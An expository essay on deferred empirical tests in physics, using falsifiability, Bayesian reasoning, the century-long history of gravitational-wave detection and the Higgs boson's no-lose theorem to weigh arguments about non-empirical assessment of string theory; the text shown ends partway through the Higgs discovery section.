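# Deferred empirical tests in physics and the debate over non-empirical theory assessment

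## What it means for a test to be deferred

A deferred test is a decisive experiment or observation that a theory implies but nobody can yet carry out. Gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, are the best-known prediction to be confirmed after such a delay. Albert Einstein predicted them in 1916 and understood that they would be remarkably weak, and physicists debated whether they were real until a conference at Chapel Hill in 1957. On 14 September 2015, the two detectors of LIGO, an observatory in the United States, registered a wave from a pair of merging black holes. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, reported it as the first direct detection, a century after the prediction.

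String theory has gone without a decisive test for about half as long, and none is in sight. It replaces point-like particles with tiny strings, and physicists have studied it since the 1970s as a candidate theory of quantum gravity, one that would unite Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. A physicist who believed in gravitational waves in 1960 and one who believes in string theory today can both tell critics that the test lies ahead. That was a good answer in 1960, but whether it is a good one now depends on what, other than hindsight, distinguishes a reasonable wait from an unreasonable one, and on whether anything short of the experiment can justify belief in the meantime.

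### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability, the most widely known criterion for whether a theory belongs to empirical science. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. In a lecture, *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper recalled that as a student in Vienna in 1919 he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the theories of Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear slightly shifted, and astronomers could check this by photographing them during an eclipse. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids some things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

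In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983) Popper stressed that falsifiability is a purely logical property. The theory needs at least one "potential falsifier", a statement that contradicts it and describes an event that someone could conceivably observe. "All swans are white" qualifies because the statement that a black swan was in a Vienna park on a given morning would contradict it. The swan need not exist, and nobody needs to be able to carry out the refutation in practice. On this definition the prediction of gravitational waves was as falsifiable in 1916, when no equipment could detect them, as it was in 2015.

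People often use "unfalsifiable" loosely for any theory without a test, and the word then covers situations that have little in common.

Some theories are compatible with any observation, and Popper's example was psychoanalysis. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, while an Adlerian could attribute both to feelings of inferiority. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would rule out. Bare claims of existence have the same defect, though less obviously. Popper considered the claim that there is a ceremony that forces the devil to appear if performed exactly. If the devil doesn't appear, the performers may have left out an essential step. The claim that a new particle exists at some unspecified mass is of this kind, and it becomes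 falsifiable only when a physicist specifies a range of masses and how the particle could be detected there.

Other theories have a deferred test in the strict sense, because they forbid something definite that nobody can yet observe. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, ruled out heavy bodies circling one another without giving off waves some fifty years before anyone began trying to detect those waves. The theory was still falsifiable during the delay, but whether it was true remained an open question.

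A theory's defenders can also keep changing what it forbids. In Popper's view, Marx's theory of history made testable predictions at first, but when events contradicted them, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. At any single moment, such a theory can be hard to distinguish from one with a genuine deferred test, because it forbids something that has not yet happened, and the difference shows only over time. Popper therefore wanted critics and defenders to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation, a demand that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes from his discussion of psychoanalysis.

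Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, assessed whole series of theories. *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970) calls these series research programmes, in which scientists protect a central core of ideas and revise the auxiliary assumptions around it. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. It is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) retells his favourite contrast, between prediction and later adjustment. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to work out when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did, whereas Marxists explained only after the event why the first socialist revolution had broken out in backward Russia. Deferred tests fit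 this scheme awkwardly. Lakatos accepted that checking a novel prediction "may take an indefinite time", and he required only theoretical progress before calling a programme scientific. Yet his definition, taken literally, makes a programme degenerating until one of its predictions succeeds, even if those predictions are bold.

### How far a result should move belief

Popper held that a successful prediction counts for little unless it was risky. He distrusted attempts to attach probabilities to theories, but probability theory makes the same point and puts a number on it. Bayes' rule states how a piece of evidence *E* should change the odds on a hypothesis *H*:

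$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds after the evidence. The right-hand side contains the odds before the evidence and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an astronomer of Halley's time gives the Newtonian account of comets odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The comet then returns in the month predicted by Halley's method. The chance of this was 0.9 if the account is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90, the odds become 90 to 4, and the probability rises to about 96 per cent. Now suppose the prediction had been only that some bright comet would appear within ten years, with a chance of 0.9 if the account is right and 0.6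 if it is wrong. When this prediction comes true, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 27 per cent.

Failing to find something changes the odds on a theory in the same way. If a theory gave a particle an even chance of turning up in a certain search, and the search finds nothing, the odds on the theory fall by half. A test that nobody has run does not change the odds. While a decisive test is deferred, any change has to come from elsewhere. It may come from an indirect test, which is an observation within reach that bears on the theory. Measurements of two orbiting stars that were steadily losing energy provided an indirect test of gravitational waves decades before LIGO detected them.

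Philosophers and physicists tend to mean different things by "confirmation". The philosopher Richard Dawid, in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), points out that for most philosophers of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis whenever it raises the hypothesis's probability, even slightly. Theoretical physicists tend to reserve the word for a theory that experiment has established beyond reasonable doubt. A philosopher who calls a theory "confirmed" can therefore seem to a physicist to be exaggerating wildly.

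When experimenters in particle physics announce a discovery, they report how often background alone, with no new effect present, would produce a signal at least as strong as the one they saw. They seldom quote the odds that a theory is true. They express the result in standard deviations, written σ (sigma), the usual measure of how widely random results scatter around their average. By convention, 3σ counts as "evidence" and 5σ as a discovery. On a bell curve, chance produces an upward fluctuation of 5σ or more about once in 3.5 million tries. The discovery threshold is high partly because experimenters look in many places at once, so smaller flukes are bound to appear somewhere, and partly because they can misjudge their instruments' errors.

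For the LIGO detection, Abbott and colleagues analysed 16 days of data and estimated that noise would produce so strong an event less than once in 203,000 years. The chance of noise producing one within those 16 days was therefore at most about two in ten million, which corresponds to slightly more than 5σ. A separate search, which looked for bursts of any shape instead of the waveforms that general relativity predicts, rated the same event at 4.6σ, so the figure depends on the analysis as well as on the event. A 5σ result means that background alone would have about one chance in 3.5 million of producing data at least that extreme. This is not the probability that the theory is wrong. Calculating that with Bayes' rule also requires the prior odds and an estimate of how well other explanations would account for the same data.

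### Underdetermination

Evidence that rules out chance may still fit more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The French physicist Pierre Duhem identified one source of it, which is that experiments test theories in groups. Under Newton's law of gravitation, a released brick cannot fall upwards, but an observer who saw one rise could suspect a hidden string before doubting the law. *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* concludes that a refutation is itself a conjecture, so scientists who follow Popper's rules may sometimes reject a true theory.

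Popper knew that logic does not compel anyone to give up a theory when an experiment goes against it, but he thought this point easy to exaggerate. When Ernest Rutherford's students fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, about one in twenty thousand bounced back. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, the positive charge was spread evenly throughout, so nothing in the leaf should have been able to turn the particles round. Rutherford and Niels Bohr gave up Thomson's model, and Popper regarded such cases as refutations about as definitive as human fallibility allows.

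Underdetermination is harder to resolve when two theories make the same predictions. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein interpreted the same equations for moving bodies differently, and Popper observed in 1982 that no crucial experiment had yet decided between their interpretations. Existing data leave theories of quantum gravity in a similar position. Each must reproduce general relativity and quantum theory under the conditions where they are known to work, so agreement with past experiments does little to distinguish the candidates. A decisive test requires conditions where their predictions differ, which on the usual view happens only at extremely high energies.

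### Energy scales

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. A gigaelectronvolt (GeV) is a billion electronvolts, and a teraelectronvolt (TeV) is a thousand GeV. According to CERN's *LHC Glossary*, 1 TeV is only about the energy of motion of a flying mosquito, but a collider packs that energy into a space about a million million times smaller than the mosquito. Mass is a form of energy, so heavier particles take more energetic collisions to produce. Higher energies also let physicists probe shorter distances.

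The electroweak scale covers energies of roughly 100 to 1,000 GeV. The W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, lie near its lower end, as does the Higgs boson, which is connected with the origin of other particles' masses. The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, has a mass of about 172 GeV (Strassler 2011). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator yet built, reaches energies well above this range. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva that runs it, began collecting data at a record 13.6 TeV (13,600 GeV) in July 2022.

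The Planck scale, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong, lies at about 10<sup>19</sup> GeV.

| | Energy (GeV) | Factor below the Planck scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments around 1900 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Electroweak scale | 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Large Hadron Collider | 1.36 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
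| Planck scale | 1.22 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 |

There is thus a gap of a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, a million billion, between the LHC and the Planck scale. The obstacle is concentrating the energy into a region about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, rather than producing enough of it. Tajik, Desrochers and Stamp (2025), in *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity*, calculate that the Planck energy would bring about five tons of water from freezing to boiling. Extrapolating from the past 125 years of experiments, they expect Planck-scale theories to remain untestable for another 300 years. That figure is only a rough guide, since a steady exponential through their start and end points gives nearer 200. The three physicists also favour a rival approach that looks for quantum gravity at low energies. They allow that gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe might provide indirect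 evidence sooner. CERN switched the LHC off in June 2026 to prepare it for a new phase from 2030, but the upgrade will mainly increase the number of collisions and will hardly narrow the gap.

String theory's own test may not have to wait for the Planck scale. *Gauge/Gravity Duality* (2025) uses the Planck length as an estimate for the size of a string. But *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?* (2025) points out that the string length is a free parameter, which only experiment can fix, so the effects of strings could appear at much lower energies. This freedom also weakens the prohibition, because a physicist who finds no strings at one energy can move the expected scale higher.

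Because the relevant energies are so far out of reach, some physicists and philosophers turn to non-empirical assessment. They judge how likely a theory is to succeed from facts about the research process, without testing the theory's own predictions. Dawid, the leading defender of this approach, claims that such facts, such as a long and fruitless search for alternatives, can make a theory considerably more likely to be right, though they can never settle the question.

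## Gravitational waves: a century from prediction to detection

For much of the century between Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves and their detection, physicists disagreed about whether general relativity predicted them. Experimenters began building detectors before theorists had settled the question.

### The prediction and its size

In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and a change in the curvature travels outwards at the speed of light. A gravitational wave is a travelling change of this kind. As it passes, it stretches distances in one direction across its path and shrinks them in the direction at right angles, and half a cycle later it does the reverse. Physicists measure its strength by the strain *h*:

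$$h=\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here *L* is the length of two perpendicular arms, and Δ*L* is the difference in length that the wave produces between them.

Einstein derived the waves in 1916 from a simplified version of his equations that holds where gravity is weak. This version closely resembles the equations of electromagnetism, which have light and radio waves among their solutions. In 1918 he corrected some mistakes and calculated how much energy the waves carry away from their source. The result, the quadrupole formula, was still wrong by a factor of two until the astronomer Arthur Eddington corrected it in 1922, according to Kennefick, in *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity*. A round star that swells and shrinks evenly gives off no waves, but two stars circling each other do. For a circular orbit, the same approximation gives a strain of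 roughly

$$h\approx\frac{4G}{c^4}\,\frac{\mu v^2}{r}$$

where *G* is Newton's constant, *c* the speed of light, *v* the speed of one body relative to the other and *r* their distance from the observer. The reduced mass μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum.

The factor 4*G*/*c*<sup>4</sup> is about 3 × 10<sup>−44</sup> in standard units, so only huge masses moving at a large fraction of the speed of light have a noticeable effect. Two black holes of 30 solar masses each, circling each other at half the speed of light, 1.3 billion light years away, produce a strain of about 2 × 10<sup>−21</sup>. A strain of 10<sup>−21</sup> would change the distance between the Earth and the Sun by about the width of an atom. Physicists in 1916 had no instrument that came close to measuring this, and they knew of no sources this strong.

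### Einstein's argument against the waves

In 1936 Einstein concluded that gravitational waves did not exist. He and his assistant Nathan Rosen had tried to solve the full equations exactly for a plane wave, which has flat, parallel wavefronts. Every solution they found contained a singularity, a place where a quantity in the equations became infinite. They inferred that no wave could exist without a singularity, and that the waves Einstein had predicted in 1916 resulted only from his simplification of the equations.

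When they submitted the paper to the *Physical Review*, the editor sent it to a referee, who wrote ten critical pages. Einstein replied that he had not authorised the editor to show the manuscript to specialists, and withdrew it. The referee was the relativist Howard Robertson, though *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) notes that his identity became known only in this century. Robertson later went through the argument with Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, and they found a mistake.

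The singularity that troubled Einstein and Rosen in their plane wave solution came from their choice of coordinates, and was as harmless as the lack of a definite longitude at the North Pole. Robertson suggested rewriting the solution in cylindrical coordinates, which made it describe waves spreading from an infinitely long axis. The remaining singularity lay on the axis, where physicists could interpret it as the matter producing the waves. Einstein revised the paper in proof, and it appeared in 1937 with the opposite conclusion. Kennefick recounts that Einstein had to lecture on his result a day after changing his mind, and told the audience that he did not know whether the waves existed. Some theorists of AI hold up Einstein's confidence in general relativity as a model, but that confidence did not extend to all of the theory's consequences.

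Rosen remained unconvinced, and at a conference in Bern in 1955 he suggested that the waves might carry no energy. A freely falling observer feels no gravity nearby, so a suitable choice of coordinates can make the energy of a gravitational field vanish at any given point. Physicists therefore calculated the energy of waves with expressions that depended on the coordinates, and Rosen found that these gave zero for the cylindrical waves. Infeld and his student Adrian Scheidegger argued that bodies moving under gravity alone, such as a pair of stars, would not lose energy to waves. If they were right, physicists would probably never detect a wave, because only gravity can move very large masses very fast.

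### The sticky-bead argument

Relativists discussed both doubts at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in January 1957. *Gravitation and General Relativity at King's College London* (2018) describes how Hermann Bondi, who chaired the session on gravitational radiation, mimicked someone waving two dumbbells and asked whether this person was transmitting energy. At the same meeting Felix Pirani showed how to describe a wave without relying on any particular coordinates, by its effect on the distance between two neighbouring particles. Richard Feynman then used Pirani's result in a thought experiment, which *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) presents with beads on a bar:

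1. Two beads sit on a rigid bar, along which they can slide with a little friction. The bar lies across the path of a gravitational wave.
2. The beads are almost free to move along the bar, so the wave makes the distance between them grow and shrink.
3. The forces between the bar's atoms resist the stretching, and the bar keeps nearly the same length.
4. The beads therefore rub back and forth against the bar, and the friction produces heat.
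5. The beads and the bar did not have this energy before the wave arrived, so the wave must have supplied it.

The argument avoids Rosen's difficulty because it needs no formula for the energy of the field. Observers who use different coordinates still agree that the bar has warmed up. But as Di Mauro and Esposito (2021) make explicit in *Towards detecting gravitational waves*, the argument shows only that the waves carry energy if they exist. Feynman was satisfied, since the waves were already solutions of the approximate equations and he expected anything that could absorb them to be able to emit them. He urged the meeting to calculate first and worry about rigour later. Bondi published a version of the argument the same year, but could not relate the strength of a wave to the energy it carried. Soon afterwards Bondi, Pirani, Ivor Robinson and Andrzej Trautman found exact wave solutions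 of the full equations, as *A road map for Feynman's adventures in the land of gravitation* (2021) recounts.

Some philosophers still reject the last step, objecting that the warming shows a transfer from the wave only if energy has to balance, which general relativity does not guarantee in every situation. *On the analogies between gravitational and electromagnetic radiative energy* (2023) replies that the argument needs only weak gravity or a sufficiently distant source. Any detector on Earth meets that condition. But showing that a bar can absorb gravitational waves did not settle whether pairs of stars emit them, and in 1965 one calculation still found that the stars would gain energy from their own radiation.

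### Weber's claimed detections

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who had attended the Chapel Hill conference, built the first detectors. They were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a ton, which vibrated naturally at about 1,660 cycles per second. A wave near that frequency would set a cylinder ringing, and crystals attached to it would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Kennefick calls the theory Weber had to work with "disabling" because it offered no particular sources to look for, and so no frequency to search.

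In 1969 Weber announced that cylinders in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory, about 1,000 kilometres apart, had repeatedly responded at the same moment. Local disturbances such as traffic should not affect both sites at once, and he calculated that the coincidences were extremely unlikely to all be due to chance. According to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), he inferred a strain of about 10<sup>−16</sup>. The energy in a wave grows with the square of the strain, so each of these events would have delivered ten billion times as much energy as an event of the same frequency and duration at 10<sup>−21</sup>. Theorists could not think of any source that would deliver nearly this much energy.

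About ten groups tried to repeat Weber's result, and *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) reports that none succeeded, even with more sensitive bars. Richard Garwin of IBM built a detector similar to Weber's and recorded a single pulse in six months. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) concludes that this pulse was most likely noise. Most physicists had dismissed Weber's claims by the end of the 1970s, but he never abandoned them and continued his work with almost no funding until his death in 2000.

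The sociologist Harry Collins used the dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists judge a detector by whether it gives the right answer, but they need a good detector to find out what the right answer is. Since no group had copied Weber's apparatus exactly, he could always attribute their failure to the differences. This is a real difficulty, but besides comparing detectors, physicists could calculate what a strain of 10<sup>−16</sup> implied about the source, and the result counted against Weber.

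### The Hulse–Taylor pulsar

In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered the system that provided the first convincing evidence for gravitational waves. PSR B1913+16 is a pulsar, a spinning neutron star whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth every 59 milliseconds. It circles a second neutron star every 7.75 hours, and *Pulsars and Gravity* (2015) puts both masses close to 1.4 times that of the Sun. If such a pair gives off gravitational waves, it must lose energy, so the two stars move closer together and complete each orbit in less time.

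Astronomers measured the arrival times of the pulses. These come early when the pulsar is on the near side of its orbit and late when it is on the far side, so the pattern reveals the size, shape and period of the orbit. The orbit is a long ellipse that turns by 4.22 degrees a year, whereas relativity turns Mercury's by only 43 arcseconds a century. The rate of turning, together with the slowing of the pulsar's clock near its companion, fixes both masses. After that, general relativity leaves nothing to adjust in the rate at which the period *P* should change:

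$$\dot P=-\frac{192\pi}{5}\left(\frac{2\pi G}{c^3P}\right)^{5/3}\frac{m_1m_2}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/3}}\,f(e)$$

The factor *f*(*e*) depends on how elongated the orbit is. For this system it is nearly 12, because the stars radiate most strongly when they are close together. The predicted change in the orbital period is −2.40 × 10<sup>−12</sup> seconds per second, a decrease of about 76 microseconds a year. The change is measurable because its effects build up. After thirty years the pulsar reaches its closest approach almost 40 seconds earlier than it would if the period had stayed constant.

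Taylor and his colleagues first reported agreement with the prediction to within about 20 per cent. *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16* (2016), which draws on 9,309 arrival times over more than thirty years, gives the observed rate as 0.9983 ± 0.0016 times the predicted rate. The comparison requires a small correction because the pulsar and the solar system accelerate differently as they move through the Galaxy. This correction depends on the pulsar's distance, which, according to *Relativistic Binary Pulsar B1913+16*, astronomers were unlikely to measure much better.

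This is a good example of an indirect test. Nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave, but the theory predicted a definite number, and measurements of the orbit could easily have contradicted it. Rival theories of gravity also allow pairs of stars to radiate, but generally at different rates, so the measurements strongly constrained several theories that had been viable.

The first results also revived the argument over theory. Agreement with the quadrupole formula supports general relativity only if the formula follows from general relativity, and in the late 1970s Peter Havas, Jürgen Ehlers and others argued that nobody had properly derived it for bodies held together by their own gravity. Many new calculations followed, most of which reached the same formula by different methods, and the dispute faded during the 1980s. Kennefick compares the dispute to the regress that Collins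 described, since theorists had been judging methods by whether they gave the accepted answer. The pulsar helped to break the circle by giving them observations to check the calculations against.

### Direct detection

Each LIGO detector splits a laser beam between two perpendicular tunnels, each four kilometres long, and then recombines the light. A passing wave changes the lengths of the tunnels by different amounts, which alters the brightness of the recombined beam. The two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, are 3,002 kilometres apart, so a real wave must reach them within about ten milliseconds of each other. An initial eight-year search found nothing, and engineers then rebuilt the detectors (Kalau 2026, *Two L-shaped detectors sit 3,002 kilometres apart in Louisiana and Washington*). The null result was only weak evidence against general relativity, because the theory predicts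 how strong a wave a given merger produces but not how often mergers happen.

The first detection, in September 2015, is named GW150914 after its date. Abbott and colleagues inferred that black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses had merged into one of 62, radiating the other three solar masses as gravitational waves. The peak strain of 1.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> corresponds to a change in the relative length of each detector's arms of about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

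A much clearer signal, GW250114, arrived on 14 January 2025. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 77 to 80, high enough that part of its fading tail was as clear as the whole of GW150914. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, estimated that black holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses had merged into one of 62.7. They used the signal for two tests.

In general relativity, mass and spin alone determine the tones at which a disturbed black hole rings. Abac and colleagues identified two of these tones and found that the frequency of the second matched the value expected from the first, though only to within about 30 per cent. This does not rule out smaller deviations from general relativity.

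Their other test concerned a theorem of Stephen Hawking's, that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease. The area of a black hole of mass *m* and spin χ (a number between 0 and 1) is

$$A=4\pi r_s^2\times\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\chi^2}}{2}$$

Here *r*<sub>s</sub> = 2*Gm*/*c*<sup>2</sup> is the radius the black hole would have if it did not spin. If we ignore the small initial spins and use the masses above and a final spin of 0.68, the total area rises from about 240,000 to 370,000 square kilometres, even though the total mass falls. But these masses come from fitting the entire signal with general relativity, which assumes the theorem. Abac and colleagues therefore estimated the initial area from the early part of the signal and the final area from the late part, and discarded the loudest stretch in between. The area still increased, at a significance of 4.4σ. Similar analyses of GW150914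 had reached only about 2σ.

By 2026 the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations had catalogued 390 candidate signals, each of which at least one search rated more likely than not to be real (*GWTC-5.0*, 2026). Their companion paper, *GWTC-5.0: Tests of General Relativity* (2026), tests the theory on the 168 most secure. In one test the collaborations subtracted from each signal the best-fitting wave that general relativity predicts and checked whether anything but noise was left. Among the 72 events from the newest batch of data, the two worst fits each had a p-value of 0.03, and chance alone should produce about two such cases in 72. One combined analysis of the ringing put general relativity's prediction at the edge of the likely range, which the collaborations think may reflect the small number of usable events. Overall they found no evidence against the theory.

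### Why the wait was reasonable

Physicists who believed in gravitational waves before 1974 relied on a theory that had passed other tests. General relativity had accounted for the precession of Mercury's orbit and predicted the bending of starlight. It would also have been strange for gravity to travel at a finite speed without producing waves. Infeld remarked that no respectable field theorist would normally deny the existence of radiation.

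The theory also related the strain to the mass, speed and distance of the source, so physicists could calculate which detectors were too insensitive to find anything. The smallest detectable strain fell from 10<sup>−16</sup> with Weber's detectors to below 10<sup>−21</sup> some 45 years later, and nobody had to revise the predicted strength of a merger's waves to explain the failed searches in between. The same calculations made physicists suspicious of Weber's signals, which could otherwise have been taken as confirmation of the theory.

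In 1960 physicists had good reasons to think gravitational waves existed but little reason to expect to detect them, since they knew of no source to look for and still disagreed about whether pairs of stars emitted them. The case for waiting later became much stronger, chiefly because of the binary pulsar. If its orbit had not shrunk, defenders of general relativity could for a few years have blamed the disputed derivation of the quadrupole formula. Once the derivation was secure, they would have had to admit, three decades before LIGO's first detection, that the theory was in serious trouble.

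## The Higgs boson: a theory that fixed where its test must occur

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and discovered it 48 years later, in 2012. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so for years no failed search could count heavily against it. In 1977 three theorists worked out that a collider able to probe energies of about 1 TeV would have to reveal either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon. Physicists call this kind of argument a no-lose theorem.

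### The problem that the Higgs field solved

The weak nuclear force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In Enrico Fermi's theory of the 1930s, this force acts only when particles meet at a single point, and the Fermi constant, *G*<sub>F</sub>, sets its strength. The theory agrees well with experiments at low energies, but the scattering probability it predicts grows with energy and eventually exceeds one. *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (Lee, Quigg and Thacker, 1977) places the start of this breakdown at about 300 GeV. T. D. Lee, a physicist at Columbia University, had already written in *Physics Today* of "irrefutable reasons" to expect major changes in Fermi's theory at very high energies.

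The remedy was a heavy particle, the W boson, that carries the force over a very short distance. At energies far below the W's mass, this exchange is indistinguishable from contact at a point. Gorringe (2026), in *Precision Muon Physics*, gives the relation between the two descriptions:

$$G_F=\frac{\sqrt2\,g^2}{8M_W^2}$$

Here *g* is the strength with which the W couples to other particles and *M*<sub>W</sub> is its mass. Experimenters at CERN found the W in 1983, with a mass of about 80 GeV. The breakdown of Fermi's theory had set only an upper limit on the energy at which something new would appear, and the W's mass was well below that limit.

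The W's mass conflicted with the theories that physicists wanted to use, which have a symmetry that requires force carriers to be massless, as the photon is. Adding masses by hand spoiled the symmetry, and calculations then produced infinities that nobody could remove. In 1964 Robert Brout and François Englert, Peter Higgs, and a third group, Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble, proposed that a field fills all of space and has a nonzero value even in a vacuum. The equations keep their symmetry, while the force carriers acquire mass by interacting with the field. Higgs pointed out that vibrations of the field would appear as a new particle. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam then built the mechanism into the electroweak theory, which unites the weak force with electromagnetism.

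In that theory the mass of the Higgs boson is

$$M_H=v\sqrt{2\lambda}$$

The field's value in a vacuum, *v*, follows from the Fermi constant through *G*<sub>F</sub> = 1/(√2 *v*<sup>2</sup>) and is 246 GeV. But the Higgs mass also depends on λ, a free parameter that measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. Lee and colleagues remarked that the Higgs mass was the only quantity in the theory that experiments had not constrained. Theoretical arguments required only that it exceed about 4 GeV. The prediction of a Higgs boson was therefore, on its own, close to one of Popper's bare claims of existence.

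### Why something had to appear near 1 TeV

In the theory, the Higgs boson also affects what happens when W bosons collide. A photon's field oscillates only at right angles to its direction of motion. A W boson has mass, so its field can also oscillate along the direction of motion. Physicists call a W in this state longitudinal.

The argument concerns two longitudinal W bosons that scatter off each other:

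1. The W bosons can exchange a photon or a Z boson, or interact directly. Each contribution grows as the fourth power of the energy, but these fastest-growing parts cancel.
2. A remainder survives that grows as the square of the energy. Without a Higgs boson, nothing in the theory cancels it.
3. For head-on collisions with total energy *E*, the remainder gives an amplitude (the quantity whose square is a probability) of

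$$a_0=\frac{E^2}{32\pi v^2}\approx\left(\frac{E}{2.5\ \text{TeV}}\right)^2$$

| Collision energy | Amplitude *a*<sub>0</sub> | Calculated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TeV | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 1 TeV | 0.16 | 3% |
| 2 TeV | 0.66 | 43% |
| 3 TeV | 1.48 | 218% |

A probability of 218 per cent is impossible, so the calculation must go wrong somewhere below 2.5 TeV. *Phenomenology of the Higgs at the hadron colliders* (2011) describes stricter tests that lower the limit to 1.7 or even 1.2 TeV.

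If a Higgs boson exists, the W bosons can exchange that as well, and this contribution cancels the remaining growth. The cancellation takes effect only at energies above the Higgs boson's own mass. The amplitude therefore climbs until about that energy and then levels off at a size of *M*<sub>H</sub><sup>2</sup>/(8π*v*<sup>2</sup>), so a heavier Higgs boson leaves it at a higher level. For pairs of W bosons alone, the amplitude stays below one if the Higgs mass is less than about 1.2 TeV. Lee and colleagues also included pairs of Z bosons, pairs of Higgs bosons, and a Higgs boson with a Z. They found one mixture of these states that scatters one and a half times as strongly as W pairs do, which tightens the bound to

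$$M_H\le\left(\frac{8\pi\sqrt2}{3G_F}\right)^{1/2}$$

The numerator is 35.5. With *G*<sub>F</sub> = 1.166 × 10<sup>−5</sup> GeV<sup>−2</sup>, the denominator is 3.50 × 10<sup>−5</sup> GeV<sup>−2</sup>. The ratio is 1.016 million GeV<sup>2</sup>, and its square root is 1,008 GeV, or about 1 TeV.

The bound assumes that the usual method of calculation works, which adds up a series of ever smaller corrections. A heavier Higgs boson would make this method fail, though it would not contradict quantum mechanics. Lee and colleagues expected that W and Z bosons would then interact strongly above about 1 TeV, forming short-lived combinations and producing showers of further W and Z bosons, much as particles made of quarks do at energies of a few GeV. Experimenters would therefore see either a Higgs boson below about 1 TeV or this new strong interaction.

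*The TeV Physics of Strongly Interacting W's and Z's* (Chanowitz and Gaillard, 1985) developed the argument for the case in which no light Higgs boson exists. It relied on the equivalence theorem, which *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions* traces to the 1970s. According to the theorem, longitudinal W bosons at high energies behave like disturbances of whatever gives them mass, so physicists can study that source by scattering W bosons, even without knowing what it consists of. Chanowitz's *Probing Electroweak Symmetry Breaking at the SSC* used similar reasoning to estimate the signal at the Superconducting Super Collider, an American machine that Congress cancelled in 1993. *Strong WW scattering at the end of the 90's* (Chanowitz, 1998) made the same case for the LHC and argued that an absence of strong scattering would show that the source of the W's mass was lighter than about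 1 TeV, even if the particles themselves had escaped detection.

### What the guarantee assumed

The theorem assumes that probabilities cannot exceed one, which is basic to quantum mechanics, and that W and Z bosons still interact at 1 TeV as the electroweak theory describes. The second assumption hardly weakens the theorem, since any departure from it would itself be a discovery. Lee and colleagues used only the first approximation, and *Phenomenology of the Higgs at the hadron colliders* points out that higher-order corrections could in principle restore sensible probabilities without a light Higgs boson. But corrections that large would mean that W bosons interact strongly, which the theorem already allows for.

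The assumption about the experiment was less secure. The LHC collides protons, and the W bosons they emit carry only a small part of the energy. Strong scattering would have appeared as a modest excess of W and Z pairs over a large background. *The Higgs boson and the physics of WW scattering* (2014) covers a study which found that the LHC would need 140 inverse femtobarns of data, a measure of the number of collisions, to guarantee a signal of at least 3σ. Each of the main experiments had collected about 10 by the time of the discovery and reached roughly 140 at the end of 2018. Without a light Higgs boson, physicists would probably have waited several more years for a result.

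If physicists had then found neither a Higgs boson nor strong scattering, they could not have saved the theory by proposing a heavier Higgs boson, because that would make W bosons scatter more strongly. They would have had to give up either the electroweak account of the W and Z bosons or a basic rule of quantum mechanics. Physicists can raise the energy at which they expect to find strings without having to make such a choice.

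### The discovery and later measurements

Indirect tests narrowed the range of possible masses long before the discovery, because the Higgs boson slightly affects other measurable quantities, including the mass of the W boson. According to *Future Colliders Symposium in Hong Kong* (2016), precise measurements pointed to a Higgs mass of no more than about 200 GeV if the standard electroweak theory was correct. Direct searches at CERN's previous collider had ruled out masses below 114 GeV. By early 2012 CMS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the LHC, had excluded the range from 127 to 600 GeV at 95 per cent confidence.

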